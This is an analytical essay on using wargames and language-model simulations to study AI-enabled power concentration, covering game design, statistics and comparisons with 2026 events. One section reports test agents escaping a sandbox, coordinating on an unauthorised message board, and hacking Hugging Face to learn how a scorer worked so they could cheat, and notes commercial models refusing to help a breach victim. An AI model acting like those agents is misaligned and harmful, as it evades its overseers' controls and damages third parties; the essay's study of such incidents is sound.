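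Designers can answer some of these objections. Payne's program showed each model only the last five turns but let the memory of a serious betrayal fade slowly, to imitate both forgetting and grudges. This follows the designer's theory of how people remember, and running the game doesn't test whether that theory is correct. Rule-breaking is less of a danger when a model can only submit moves in words, because it then has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent with tools and network access.

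Matlin and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies, argue that language models are fast approaching the strategic planning ability of human experts and will one day exceed it. They note that military organisations already use models in open-ended wargames to gain insight into real decisions, and call for more research into whether people can understand and safely rely on the results. However, greater ability would not make models better substitutes for people, because a player who plans better than any president is a poor guide to what a president would do.

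Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support games in which people still make the decisions under study. A model can draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, suggest how an opponent might respond, and help the white cell judge an unusual move. It can also search hundreds of pages of debrief notes for places where a player's explanation doesn't match what the player did.

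League and Dawson reply that governments will increasingly use AI in security decisions, so games should include AI where real institutions would. In an exercise on an AI-enabled coup, a language model could play the AI workforce while people play the generals, judges and officials. If the question is how that workforce would handle an order the courts have forbidden, a language model is a better player than a person pretending to be one, because the researcher needs data about models.

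### Learning about people without asking them

Human players can object to the game. The designers of Intelligence Rising, for example, changed how the game handles compute because a participant asked them to. Language models can write objections too, but they have no experience of their own to draw on when correcting the designer, and a program that accepts only legal moves will discard anything else they write.

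If a defence ministry used simulated officers to learn whether real ones would carry out an unlawful order, its answer would be assembled from what people have written about officers. The real officers would have no chance to say that the order was ambiguous, or that they would have called a lawyer first. If the ministry then assumed they would obey, it might see no need for a procedure through which they could refuse. A simulated public raises the same problem on a larger scale. Adding simulated voters to a game that had none takes almost no effort, but officials could then claim to have considered the public's reaction without hearing from any real voters.

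Panda and Reddie suggest that nuclear strategists write more about restraint, partly because future models will learn from what they write. This is sensible advice, but it also shows that models are likely to pick up the views of people who publish a lot, as strategists do. The sergeants, clerks and prosecutors whose cooperation a coup requires publish very little.

People also learn from playing a game. A general who has to decide in a game, in front of colleagues, whether to question a president's order practises making that decision and learns which of them would support him. When a model plays the general, the researchers still get their data, but no officer gets that practice.

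## How the design of a game shapes its results

The exercises described so far differ in how many times players can repeat them, who decides the results, and how much anyone wrote down. A language model can play the same game hundreds of times, while a cabinet minister may have time for only one run.

| Exercise | Players | Runs | What decided the results | Who played the AI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
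| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12 people, many working or training in AI | 43 studied | Facilitator's judgement, points and dice | Nobody; dice settled whether it was safe | Forms for 17 games, some client reports, facilitators' memories |
| RAND's National Security Council exercises | 10–16 officials and analysts per run | 6 (Two Moonshots), 4 (Robot Insurgency), 10 (Viral Uplift) | A script written in advance | Nobody | Notes taken during play |
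| AI Futures Project | 12 in one session that a player described | About 25 before AI 2027 | Facilitator's judgement | A participant, with values set by dice | Scattered accounts by players |
| RAND Europe's ministerial exercises | 15–20 senior officials per session | 3 | A script written in advance | Nobody | Organisers' summary |
| Sentient Futures | 19 leaders of the animal movement | 1 in Warsaw, after two earlier versions | Organisers' judgement | Nobody | Organisers' account |
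| Brennan Center | 175 former officials and others in total | 5 | A game designer's control and dice | No AI workforce in the game | Articles by organisers and players |
| Fable Studio | Language models as executives | 20 | Another language model | No AI character | Complete log |
| Payne | Three language models as heads of state | 21 | A fixed formula | No AI character | Every move, with stated reasons |

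In every exercise with human players, someone on the organisers' side wrote the script or ruled on the results. Only the AI Futures Project had a human play the AI.

### The scenario and the cast

Players learn from the scenario what is urgent before they make any decisions. In *Article Review 157*, a review of work on wargames as a research method, Tecott (2022) asks whether players' behaviour in one "road to war", the chain of events that leads them into a crisis, would carry over to another. The willingness of RAND's players to work with China depended on whether the opponent was China or a rogue AI, which gives some reason to doubt that behaviour would carry over.

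Designers also cut the background short to make sure the crisis happens. Drawing on his experience at the US Naval War College, where he chaired the wargaming department, Rubel (2006) warns in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that if designers simplify the politics so that the fighting can start, nobody can then use those politics to judge whether the players fought wisely. Similarly, a game that opens nine months before superintelligence can't show that slow diplomacy fails, because the designers left no time for it.

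Players sometimes "fight the scenario", Rubel's term for objecting to the story so that they have an excuse if they lose. The organiser then has to work out whether an objection is an excuse or a useful correction. The participant who asked Intelligence Rising's designers to model compute separately was offering a useful correction.

The usual remedy is to play several scenarios that differ in one respect. Rubel suggests writing down the personalities of an enemy's leaders and how much influence each has, then playing again with a different leadership. A designer interested in power concentration could give the chief executive a loyal board in some runs and a hostile one in others. But this divides an already small number of runs. Four runs split between two scenarios leave two of each, too few to tell the effect of the board from the effect of the participants.

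Missing roles are easier to fix. A designer who wants to know what courts would do can add a player as a judge. But every extra player lengthens the turns and leaves everyone else with less to do. Rubel argues that too much detail can harm a game as much as leaving something out, because it hides the relationship under study. He would include only what bears on the game's purpose. A game about who controls a company's AI therefore needs a judge and a board of directors more than a realistic model of chip production.

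### Who plays

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with a technical background in AI concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. Players who met in person were also more creative and less distracted than those who played online. If one group nationalises its AI companies and another doesn't, the reason may be that the groups had different players.

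Experimenters deal with differences in players' prior knowledge and prejudices by randomly assigning players to versions of a game. This spreads the differences roughly evenly across the versions and makes them comparable, but the players still don't represent anyone beyond the people the organisers recruited.

Recruiting more widely can bring in players who take the game less seriously. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game whose designers looked for players among military and security staff, students, the general public and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some players ignored their assigned goals. They tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which was mathematically impossible, or provoked other players, or used nuclear weapons at random. Retired generals would probably take the game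 more seriously, but researchers can't recruit a thousand of them. The designers therefore asked all players about their expertise, so that researchers could later check whether experts play differently.

Organisers of exercises on power concentration also struggle to recruit the people whose behaviour matters most, those who would abuse exceptional power if they had the chance. Such people have little reason to volunteer, and even less to explain their thinking honestly in the debrief. Recruiting experts or large numbers of players does not solve this problem. Researchers can therefore learn more from these games about how people respond to a would-be dictator than about who would become one.

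### Who decides what happens

Rubel points out that umpires who rule freely on players' moves may need a certain situation to arise by a certain time for the game to serve its purpose. They then invent plausible events that lead to it. This is acceptable if the purpose is to teach or to find flaws in a plan, but in Rubel's view such a game cannot show who would win.

Tecott adds that adjudicators often work quickly and out of sight, with their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without admitting it. This concern applies to Intelligence Rising, which its designers intended mainly for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators used somewhat different methods to decide whether a government could nationalise a company and whether an advanced AI system was safe.

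Dice remove some of the adjudicator's discretion, but luck can then dominate the result. In a board game that Rubel's students played, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It rolled five hits in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand, and shattered a much larger Blue fleet. A student complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". In a thousand repetitions, the result would have been an obvious fluke, but organisers run most wargames only once. The same caution applies to the Brennan Center game in which two dice largely determined whether soldiers killed protesters.

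The most thorough remedy is to write down every rule beforehand and tell the players. SIGNAL has no umpire. Its rules give each action a fixed cost and effect, so the online version could run without anyone judging the outcomes. The designers gave up some realism to do this. For example, one player can build infrastructure in the same turn, and so in the same amount of time, as another launches a missile. Fixed rules also still contain the designer's opinions, but in formulas, where players are less likely to notice them.

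### A monopoly written into the rules

Suppose that a game has two AI developers, with 60% and 40% of the available compute. At the end of each turn, the rules divide the compute again. Each developer's new share is proportional to its old share raised to some power *k*, so a leader with share *s* moves to

*s*ᵏ / (*s*ᵏ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ).

With *k* at 1.5, the leader's 0.6 becomes about 0.465 and the rival's 0.4 becomes about 0.253. The leader now has 65% of the sum, and the next turn repeats the calculation with that figure.

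| Power *k* | Start | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 57% | 55% | 53% |

A designer could defend any of these rules. Setting *k* above 1 suits a world in which AI speeds up AI research, so a lead tends to grow, while setting it below 1 suits one in which ideas leak and followers copy them easily. But the choice of *k* alone determines whether the game ends close to monopoly or close to equality, before the players have made any decisions. With *k* at 1.5, even a lead of 51% to 49% grows to about 91% to 9% in ten turns.

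The rule also affects how useful the players' policies appear. Suppose a regulator takes five percentage points from the leader every turn and gives them to the rival. With *k* at 1.5, the leader has about 59% after three turns, instead of the 80% it would have had without the regulator. With *k* at 0.7, the same policy reduces the leader to about 46% by the second turn, which puts the rival ahead. Players in the first game would conclude that regulation had saved competition, and players in the second that it had punished success, although the only difference was the designer's choice of *k*.

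Researchers can address this by publishing the rule and playing the game with several values of *k*. If players take over the leading company at every value, their decision doesn't depend on this assumption. If they do so only when *k* is high, the researcher has found a condition worth studying. However, each additional value requires its own set of runs, and evidence about which value is right has to come from the AI industry rather than the game.

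Leaving out a rule can also shape a game's results. SIGNAL's designers were studying whether players would use nuclear weapons, so they did not attach a heavy penalty to doing so, because the penalty itself could have produced the restraint they wanted to observe. Players had to develop their own norms and threats. But the game also differed from the real world because a nuclear strike carried about the same penalty as any other military action. Similarly, a game about coups with no legal penalty for seizing power would leave out something that real plotters have to consider.

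### Playing with nothing to lose

Wargamers have long known that players take more risks than they would in the real role. Rubel gives three reasons: no lives are at stake, no subordinate commanders protest when a player puts them in needless danger, and players don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. In Cold War games, Blue players commonly lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions. League and Dawson similarly warn that games give players a strong bias towards action.

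In a game about the seizure of power, players can attempt a coup without risking prison, or defy the president without risking their careers or their families' safety. The lack of real stakes makes both the attempt and the refusal too easy, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. In the Brennan Center's game, the players acting as generals may have been braver than real generals would be, and the player acting as president may have been bolder than a real president.

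Designers try to compensate for the lack of real stakes by making the game absorbing, with experienced players, vivid briefings and decisions that affect later turns. Tecott also suggests virtual reality. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, the article she reviews, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) favour wargames partly because they immerse people more than surveys do. Immersion takes money and time, and a rich, unpredictable setting makes it harder to isolate what caused a decision. Even when a game is immersive, Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players behave as leaders would with millions of lives at stake.

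A designer can do more about the lack of consequences after the final turn. If players don't know which turn is the last, they have a reason to protect their reputation and keep something in reserve. SIGNAL's designers considered ending the game at random but chose a fixed number of rounds because the board version had to fit into scheduled events. Organisers face the same limitation when a minister is booked for only two hours.

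### What gets written down

In a lecture on wargaming, Reddie (2024) says that data collection is often incidental to the game. Organisations keep their data closed and often treat their game designs as intellectual property. Reddie also lists bias towards the sponsor as a problem with wargaming. Rubel observes that people have little incentive to criticise a game in which someone has invested heavily.

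Pooling the conclusions of many games doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it appeared across wargames. The organisation mainly collected the comments of senior experts, and the same experts were invited to game after game. An expert could repeat a favourite idea at each one, and every repetition counted as new support. Pooling findings from AI exercises could lead to the same mistake, because their organisers share formats, co-authors and sometimes players.

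Games about different things can also appear to agree. In Rubel's example, two games each ended with the loss of several ships of the same type. One carefully tested whether such ships could defend themselves. The other was about how commanders handle reports, so its umpires had paid little attention to the ships' defences. Only the losses in the first game are evidence about the ships. Likewise, if a company ends up with most of the compute in a game about missile defence, that adds little support to a similar result in a game about competition between companies.

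According to *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, the report of a 2017 working group, a game is valid only if its organisers play the game they designed and report it honestly and completely. In practice, researchers can state before the first run what they will count, record every move automatically and publish all runs, including uneventful ones. SIGNAL's online version logs every action and conversation, and its designers published the rules and planned to release anonymised data.

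Full disclosure can make officials less candid as players; a serving general may not say while being recorded that he would disobey the president. Published rules also let later players prepare, and a detailed record of a successful coup could help people plan a real one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules, the number of runs and the count of each outcome, while keeping names and operational details private.

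### What four runs or 43 can establish

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players called for international cooperation against the rogue AI. If the chance of this in any single run were 40%, it would still happen in all four with a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. A 95% interval usually excludes a value only if it would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval here runs from about 40% to 100%. Fewer than half of all groups might therefore call for cooperation, even though all four of these did.

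The same reasoning applies to events that never occurred in a set of games. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. If each game had an 8% chance of such a delay, 43 games would pass without one nearly 3% of the time, so the confidence interval for that chance extends from zero to about 8%.

This assumes that the 43 games were independent, but games that share a facilitator may resemble one another. Suppose, for illustration, that four facilitators led an average of 10.75 games each, and that the results of games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2. A correlation of 0 would mean that they were no more alike than any two games, and 1 that they were identical. The standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (10.75 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.95. The 43 games then carry as much information as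 about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 8% to about 22%.

Intelligence Rising in fact had three facilitators, who led 20, 19 and 15 games, some of them jointly. If the games were split into three equal groups with the same correlation, they would give about as much information as 12 independent games, and the upper limit would be about 27%. The correlation is a guess, because the study has no game-by-game count of outcomes to estimate it from.

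All these intervals apply only to further runs of the same game, with the same rules and similar players. They do not give the probability that a real company would delay its system. Enough runs of a badly designed game would shrink the interval to almost nothing without correcting any error caused by the design.

### Thought experiment or laboratory

Wargamers disagree about what kind of knowledge a game can provide. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024 preprint, not peer reviewed) treats wargames as immersive thought experiments. Players use what they know to build a picture of the situation and then act on it. In this view, a game is valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect that picture. Whether the decisions succeed matters less, partly because success may depend on dice.

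The preprint doesn't require players to be consistent either. The same player may see the same situation differently the next time, and two players may make the same choice for different reasons. A player acting as a general might refuse an order because he thinks it's illegal or because he thinks it will fail. Researchers can tell whether a better plan would have changed his mind only if they know his reasoning, which he may explain in the debrief.

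Rubel reaches a similar position by asking what is unknown. He uses the analyst John Hanley's scale of uncertainty, which begins with engineering problems, where everything relevant is known. The scale then moves to problems where only the odds are known, to contests whose result depends on opponents' free choices, and finally to problems so poorly understood that people can't identify all the important elements. AI-enabled power concentration is of this last sort, because nobody knows how capable the systems will be or who will obey whom. Rubel calls the knowledge that games provide about such problems "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and potential causal links, and a person must judge whether they apply.

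The weakness of this approach is that almost any game counts as a success. If any sincere decision is valid, then players who misunderstand AI still produce valid results, which are useful for studying the players but not for learning about AI. According to *wargaming research*, an academic's research page, some practitioners go further and call wargaming an art that no one can evaluate systematically.

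In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, the social scientists Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) describe wargamers as forming guild-like communities that have often resisted advances in social science. They and others want more games that are repeated under controlled conditions, which they call experimental wargames.

In SIGNAL, for example, three players lead the imaginary countries of Orange, Green and Purple, two of which have nuclear weapons. In the control version, the nuclear states have only traditional nuclear weapons, which destroy large areas. In the other version, they also have smaller, more precise ones and ones that disable electronics. Players are assigned to a version at random and everything else stays the same, so a difference in how often they use nuclear weapons should be due to the new weapons. By the time of Letchford and colleagues' article, the team had data from 461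 online games of about an hour each and 26 board games of about four hours each.

Even with this much control, the online and board versions produced different results. The three countries won about equally often online, but Orange, which has no nuclear weapons, won considerably more often in the board version. Letchford and colleagues can't tell whether people play differently around a table or whether 26 games were too few. Since the format may affect who wins, real-world outcomes could differ from the game's by much more.

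Experiments also need many runs. The coup exercise proposed earlier would play each version ten times, which is enough to detect only very large effects. If the president's order took effect in eight runs with an AI workforce and three without one, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the workforce made no difference. Nine runs against three would be significant. League and Dawson, who favour controlled games, say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs.

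Researchers who use wargames as experiments disagree about whether the games should aim to predict behaviour. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism instead. Tecott replies that a game that can identify the causes of behaviour should also help researchers estimate how likely that behaviour is under given conditions. She seems right, provided that the conditions in the game resemble those outside it, which running the game more times can't establish.

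Open and controlled games work best in sequence. Wargamers replying to a critic in War on the Rocks, a defence and security site, support combining games with analysis and exercises in a "cycle of research". An open game run by the Brennan Center produced the idea that a governor might resist a president because he needs back the police officers the president has called up. Few researchers would have thought to test this before, and a controlled game could now vary how many officers are called up. Nearly all the published work on AI and power with human players still comes from open games. The experimenters are therefore right that it can't support claims about how often something happens or what causes it, but without it they would not know which causes to test.

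### False lessons

A bad game can be worse than no game, because people remember what they experience. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, by the American advocacy group ARI, uses the term "negative learning" for participants absorbing wrong lessons from an imperfect exercise and turning them into rules of thumb. The 2017 working group also noted that a game's usefulness can be negative.

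Rubel gives an example of what he calls "valid-looking garbage" from the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario put Blue on the brink of war, and its commanders had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts on the control team played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders to strike first and win a smashing victory. Afterwards the organisers concluded that computer networks had given commanders a valuable advantage in speed, but the speed also depended on national leaders who approved everything at a pace that Rubel considers unrealistic. Because the game appeared successful, the organisers had no obvious reason to look for the mistake.

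An exercise on AI could easily teach the same false lesson. If the umpires approve emergency powers within minutes because the schedule is tight, officials may conclude that concentrating authority works well in a crisis. If nobody plays a court, they may conclude that courts are irrelevant. Conversely, players who defeat every coup in an afternoon may become too confident that coups can be stopped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by how much players' beliefs about AI could change during a game of Intelligence Rising. The game can therefore teach players a lot, including false lessons if its rules are wrong.

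Some lessons carry little of this risk because players can check them. In a homeland security game that Rubel mentions, a state's emergency agency discovered that federal help would not arrive without a formal request, which the officials could confirm by reading the law. Organisers can protect players by using the debrief to explain which turning points resulted from a player's choice, which from a rule and which from an umpire's guess, though this takes time at the end of a long day. The audience needs the same explanation, since commanders and ministers who never attended may act on a two-page summary. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a catalogue of ways that professional military games fail, includes the audience among its headings.

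### Which claims each design can support

A claim that something is possible needs the least evidence. A single open run can support it, as when the AIs in one AI Futures session declined to build their successors. An event that the organisers wrote into the script shows only that they had thought of it.

To support a claim about how one event led to another, a game needs a record of reasons as well as moves. Rubel recommends the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's method for studying military history, which is to establish the facts, trace effects back to their causes and then evaluate people's choices. In a game, the analyst must also separate the causes supplied by players from those supplied by the umpire. The Brennan Center's account of the generals' questions meets much of this standard because it describes what each general asked and how the president reacted. The employees'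 strike in the animal game falls short of it because the organisers scripted the cause of the strike's collapse.

Scripted discussions such as RAND's are best at finding gaps in preparedness. Rubel would not call them wargames. He thinks an event whose only data are what participants said deserves less weight than a real game, and wargamers disparagingly call such an event a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". But discussion may be enough to find gaps. When officials found that they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, anyone with the right clearance could then check whether a plan existed. Such a finding is useful even if the scenario is unrealistic, provided that the missing plan would also be useful in other crises.

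To claim how often an outcome occurs, researchers must define it beforehand, run the same game many times, and count the results. Of the exercises in the first table, the language-model simulations come closest to meeting these requirements. Sam Altman's character regained control of OpenAI in four of Fable's 20 runs, which is compatible with a rate of about 6% to 44% in further runs of that simulation. Intelligence Rising has more than twice as many games as Fable has runs, but no such counts.

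A causal claim needs all of this and also a comparison in which only one thing changes and players are randomly assigned to a version. None of the exercises with human players in the table made such a comparison. Payne's games with and without deadlines come close, but their stories also differed. A partial comparison is possible for Intelligence Rising. In 2023 its designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI, and they left the games that used it out of their study. Comparing those games with the ones in the study would give a first indication of whether a clearer menu of policies changes what governments do in the game. It would not be an experiment, because the players, the facilitators and AI itself had also changed.

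## Comparing the games with later events

Some real events now closely resemble these games. Judging fairly whether a game was right requires a claim that was written down before the event and that the event could have proved false. It also requires an account of what happened that the game left out. "Advanced AI will cause a security crisis" is almost impossible to disprove. "Before August 2026, AI agents in a developer's own test will break into another company" would have been an excellent forecast, but no organiser appears to have made it.

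Most of these exercises cannot be scored as forecasts, because the organisers recorded no probabilities and chose scenarios to force players to make decisions. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and those months passed without a robot attack on Los Angeles. It would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast, or to count a later event that partly resembles the scenario as a successful one. Organisers and players did make narrower claims about how people would act in a crisis, and later events can test some of them.

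### Robot Insurgency and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

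Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face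 had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and the two companies identified the attacker by comparing what they had found.

| In Robot Insurgency | In July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At first nobody could say who was behind the attack | Hugging Face recognised an AI agent but did not know its owner | Hit |
| Players expected the government to depend on companies for information | The two companies established the link themselves | Hit |
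| Players wanted to know whether the attack was an accident | OpenAI had not intended it | Hit |
| The attack killed 26 people and disrupted power, water and vehicles | Agents broke into one company's systems and misused a few accounts elsewhere | Miss |
| Agents spread worldwide, beyond anyone's control | OpenAI could shut the agents down | Miss |
| Nobody knew the agents' goals | Investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning | Miss |
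| Players considered China's cooperation vital | The agents had not spread in a way that required it | Cannot judge |
| Players disagreed about civil defence | The public had nothing to defend against | Cannot judge |

The matches with later events come from the starting puzzle and the players' judgements, and the mismatches come from the more dramatic parts of the script. This is mildly encouraging for the players, but their judgements were also safer predictions than the script's, because investigators of almost any cyberattack want to know who did it and whether it was deliberate.

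The agents' motive was more ordinary than anything in the scenario. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. OpenAI's account emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more than METR's does. Neither account is fully independent, since OpenAI was describing its own failure, and it set the scope of METR's review and could remove non-public information from it. METR says its report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions.

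The exercise also began too late to include the decisions that might have prevented the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI shut down an internal software service on 5 July after agents took it over, but resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. RAND's players asked for better tools to trace an attack, but in this case an engineer with the authority and willingness to stop a test would have been more useful.

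RAND's players had also argued that defending against AI would require more AI. Hugging Face did use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused. Their safeguards, meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, could not distinguish an attacker from a victim investigating an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

The federal government had every role in RAND's exercise but only a small one in July. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the FBI had been notified. The White House said it was monitoring the situation. In Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), the Democratic senator Ron Wyden and the former Trump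 adviser Steve Bannon blame the limited response on the president's ties to the industry. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers were still debating in October whether existing law makes a developer liable for what its agents do.

Control over the decisive system therefore stayed with one company throughout. OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the model family by 23 July, but then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody outside the company could have done this, and outsiders learned what had happened largely from what OpenAI chose to share.

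### Intelligence Rising and cooperation in 2026

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that cooperation is hard and that teams usually achieved it only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. They wrote this before 2026, so it meets the first condition for a fair test. Later events could disprove the claim about governments, but the claim that cooperation is hard is too vague to test.

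The pauses of 2026 do little to test it. OpenAI announced the first in August, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic wrote that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Each company stopped because of its own agents' behaviour, without a competitor promising to do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace across companies and countries, which suggests that adequate tools did not yet exist.

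The pauses are stronger evidence against the finding that no team in the games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This only partly contradicts the finding, which was about radically transformative AI in the last turn before somebody won. A company gives up much less by holding back one model in a series than a team would have by delaying at that point.

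The pledges on embedded evaluators are the best evidence against the conclusion. The news agency ANI reported that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. Two direct rivals had made the same commitment without a government ordering them to, whereas players in the games rarely prioritised audits. But letting outsiders watch is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry had no need to slow down together. Whether the pledges count as cooperation depends on what the evaluators may see and publish.

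The White House accord of 29 September fits the conclusion better, though imperfectly. President Trump brought together Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign it, so the initiative came at least partly from the top of government. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, which is far from nationalisation. It also followed the summer's hacks, which is consistent with the game's finding about reactive governments. But the administration had announced voluntary cybersecurity tests in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so its policy was not wholly reactive.

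It is too early to judge the dialogue between the United States and China. Axios reported that in late September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. RAND's players had wanted something similar, but they were recommending it rather than predicting it, and nothing suggests that the exercise influenced either government. The agreement sets no limit on AI development, so neither side has yet had to make a concession that would tempt it to cheat.

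Espionage is a clearer match between the games and later events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights and research secrets among the most common events across all their games. In April 2026, the White House accused mainly Chinese entities of extracting American AI models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is one government's accusation against its rival, and people had worried about such theft well before the games, so the designers deserve only modest credit for predicting it.

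In September, Axios reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This decision is relevant to who has access to powerful AI, but not to cooperation between rivals. Forethought lists exclusive access as a risk factor for a coup, although OpenAI's stated concern was that the model had reached its "critical" level of cyber risk. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models illustrates the disadvantage for defenders outside such a group. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian news report, mentions that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds and later lifted the order. Both cases fit the unequal distribution of power that Intelligence Rising's designers built into the game, so they support the designers' assumption more than any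 result of play.

### The Brennan Center games and the second Trump administration

In the Brennan Center games, the president's team could use only actions that Donald Trump had publicly supported, so when he later took such actions, he was mostly doing what he had said he would do. The responses of judges, officers, governors and prosecutors are a better test of the games, because the players had to work those out for themselves.

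| In the games | Documented event | Administration's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president fires inspectors general | Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that this was unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued | The Constitution lets the president remove them | Hit |
| He withholds money that Congress appropriated | The Government Accountability Office found in May 2025 that the Transportation Department had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers | The department was reviewing the programme | Hit |
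| He sends the National Guard into cities, and a judge dismisses the lawsuit | Trump sent the Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy it in Illinois | The troops were protecting federal officers and property | Hit on the action, miss on the courts |
| The attorney general replaces reluctant prosecutors and gets charges | A new prosecutor charged James Comey and Letitia James in autumn 2025. A judge dismissed both cases in November | The appointment was lawful and the charges justified | Hit on the action, miss on the result |
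| Mass detention fails for lack of money | Congress provided $45 billion for immigration detention in July 2025 | The money was needed to enforce immigration law | Miss on the money |
| The president ignores court rulings | Judge James Boasberg found probable cause for contempt in April 2025 over deportation flights | Officials had obeyed the written order | Disputed |
| Large protests backfire | Protests in Los Angeles preceded the Guard's deployment there | The unrest required troops | Too vague |

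The most instructive differences between the game and later events concern the courts. The game's president invoked the Insurrection Act, whereas in 2025 Trump relied on a narrower law. A federal appeals court deferred to him over Los Angeles, but in *Trump v. Illinois* the Supreme Court found that the government had not identified a legal basis for using the military to enforce the law in Illinois. That was a preliminary order about a different statute, so the game's judge may still have been right about the Insurrection Act. Courts did not always restrain the president. In September 2025, for example, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued.

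The prosecutions show how a missing player can affect a game's result. Comey, a former FBI director, and James, New York's attorney general, had both clashed with Trump. The head of the prosecutors' office left under pressure, and his replacement obtained the charges, much as in the game. Judge Cameron Currie then threw the cases out because the replacement had not been lawfully appointed. When prosecutors tried again to charge James in December, two grand juries declined. Grand jurors are ordinary citizens, and the published accounts of the games don't mention anyone playing that role.

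The generals' questions slowed the president in the game, but this is hard to check against events. Court rulings and official announcements do not show whether serving officers raised similar questions in private in 2025. The president in the game fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs only after the chairman had raised objections, whereas Trump dismissed his chairman in February 2025, months before the first deployment. Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also moved to replace the services' top lawyers, saying that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

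Real governors' actions only loosely matched the game. The game's Republican governor wanted to keep his soldiers at home because his state needed them, but the Republican governor of Texas authorised his Guard to go to Illinois. Oklahoma's Republican governor did object to sending one state's troops into another, but he cited states' rights rather than his own state's needs.

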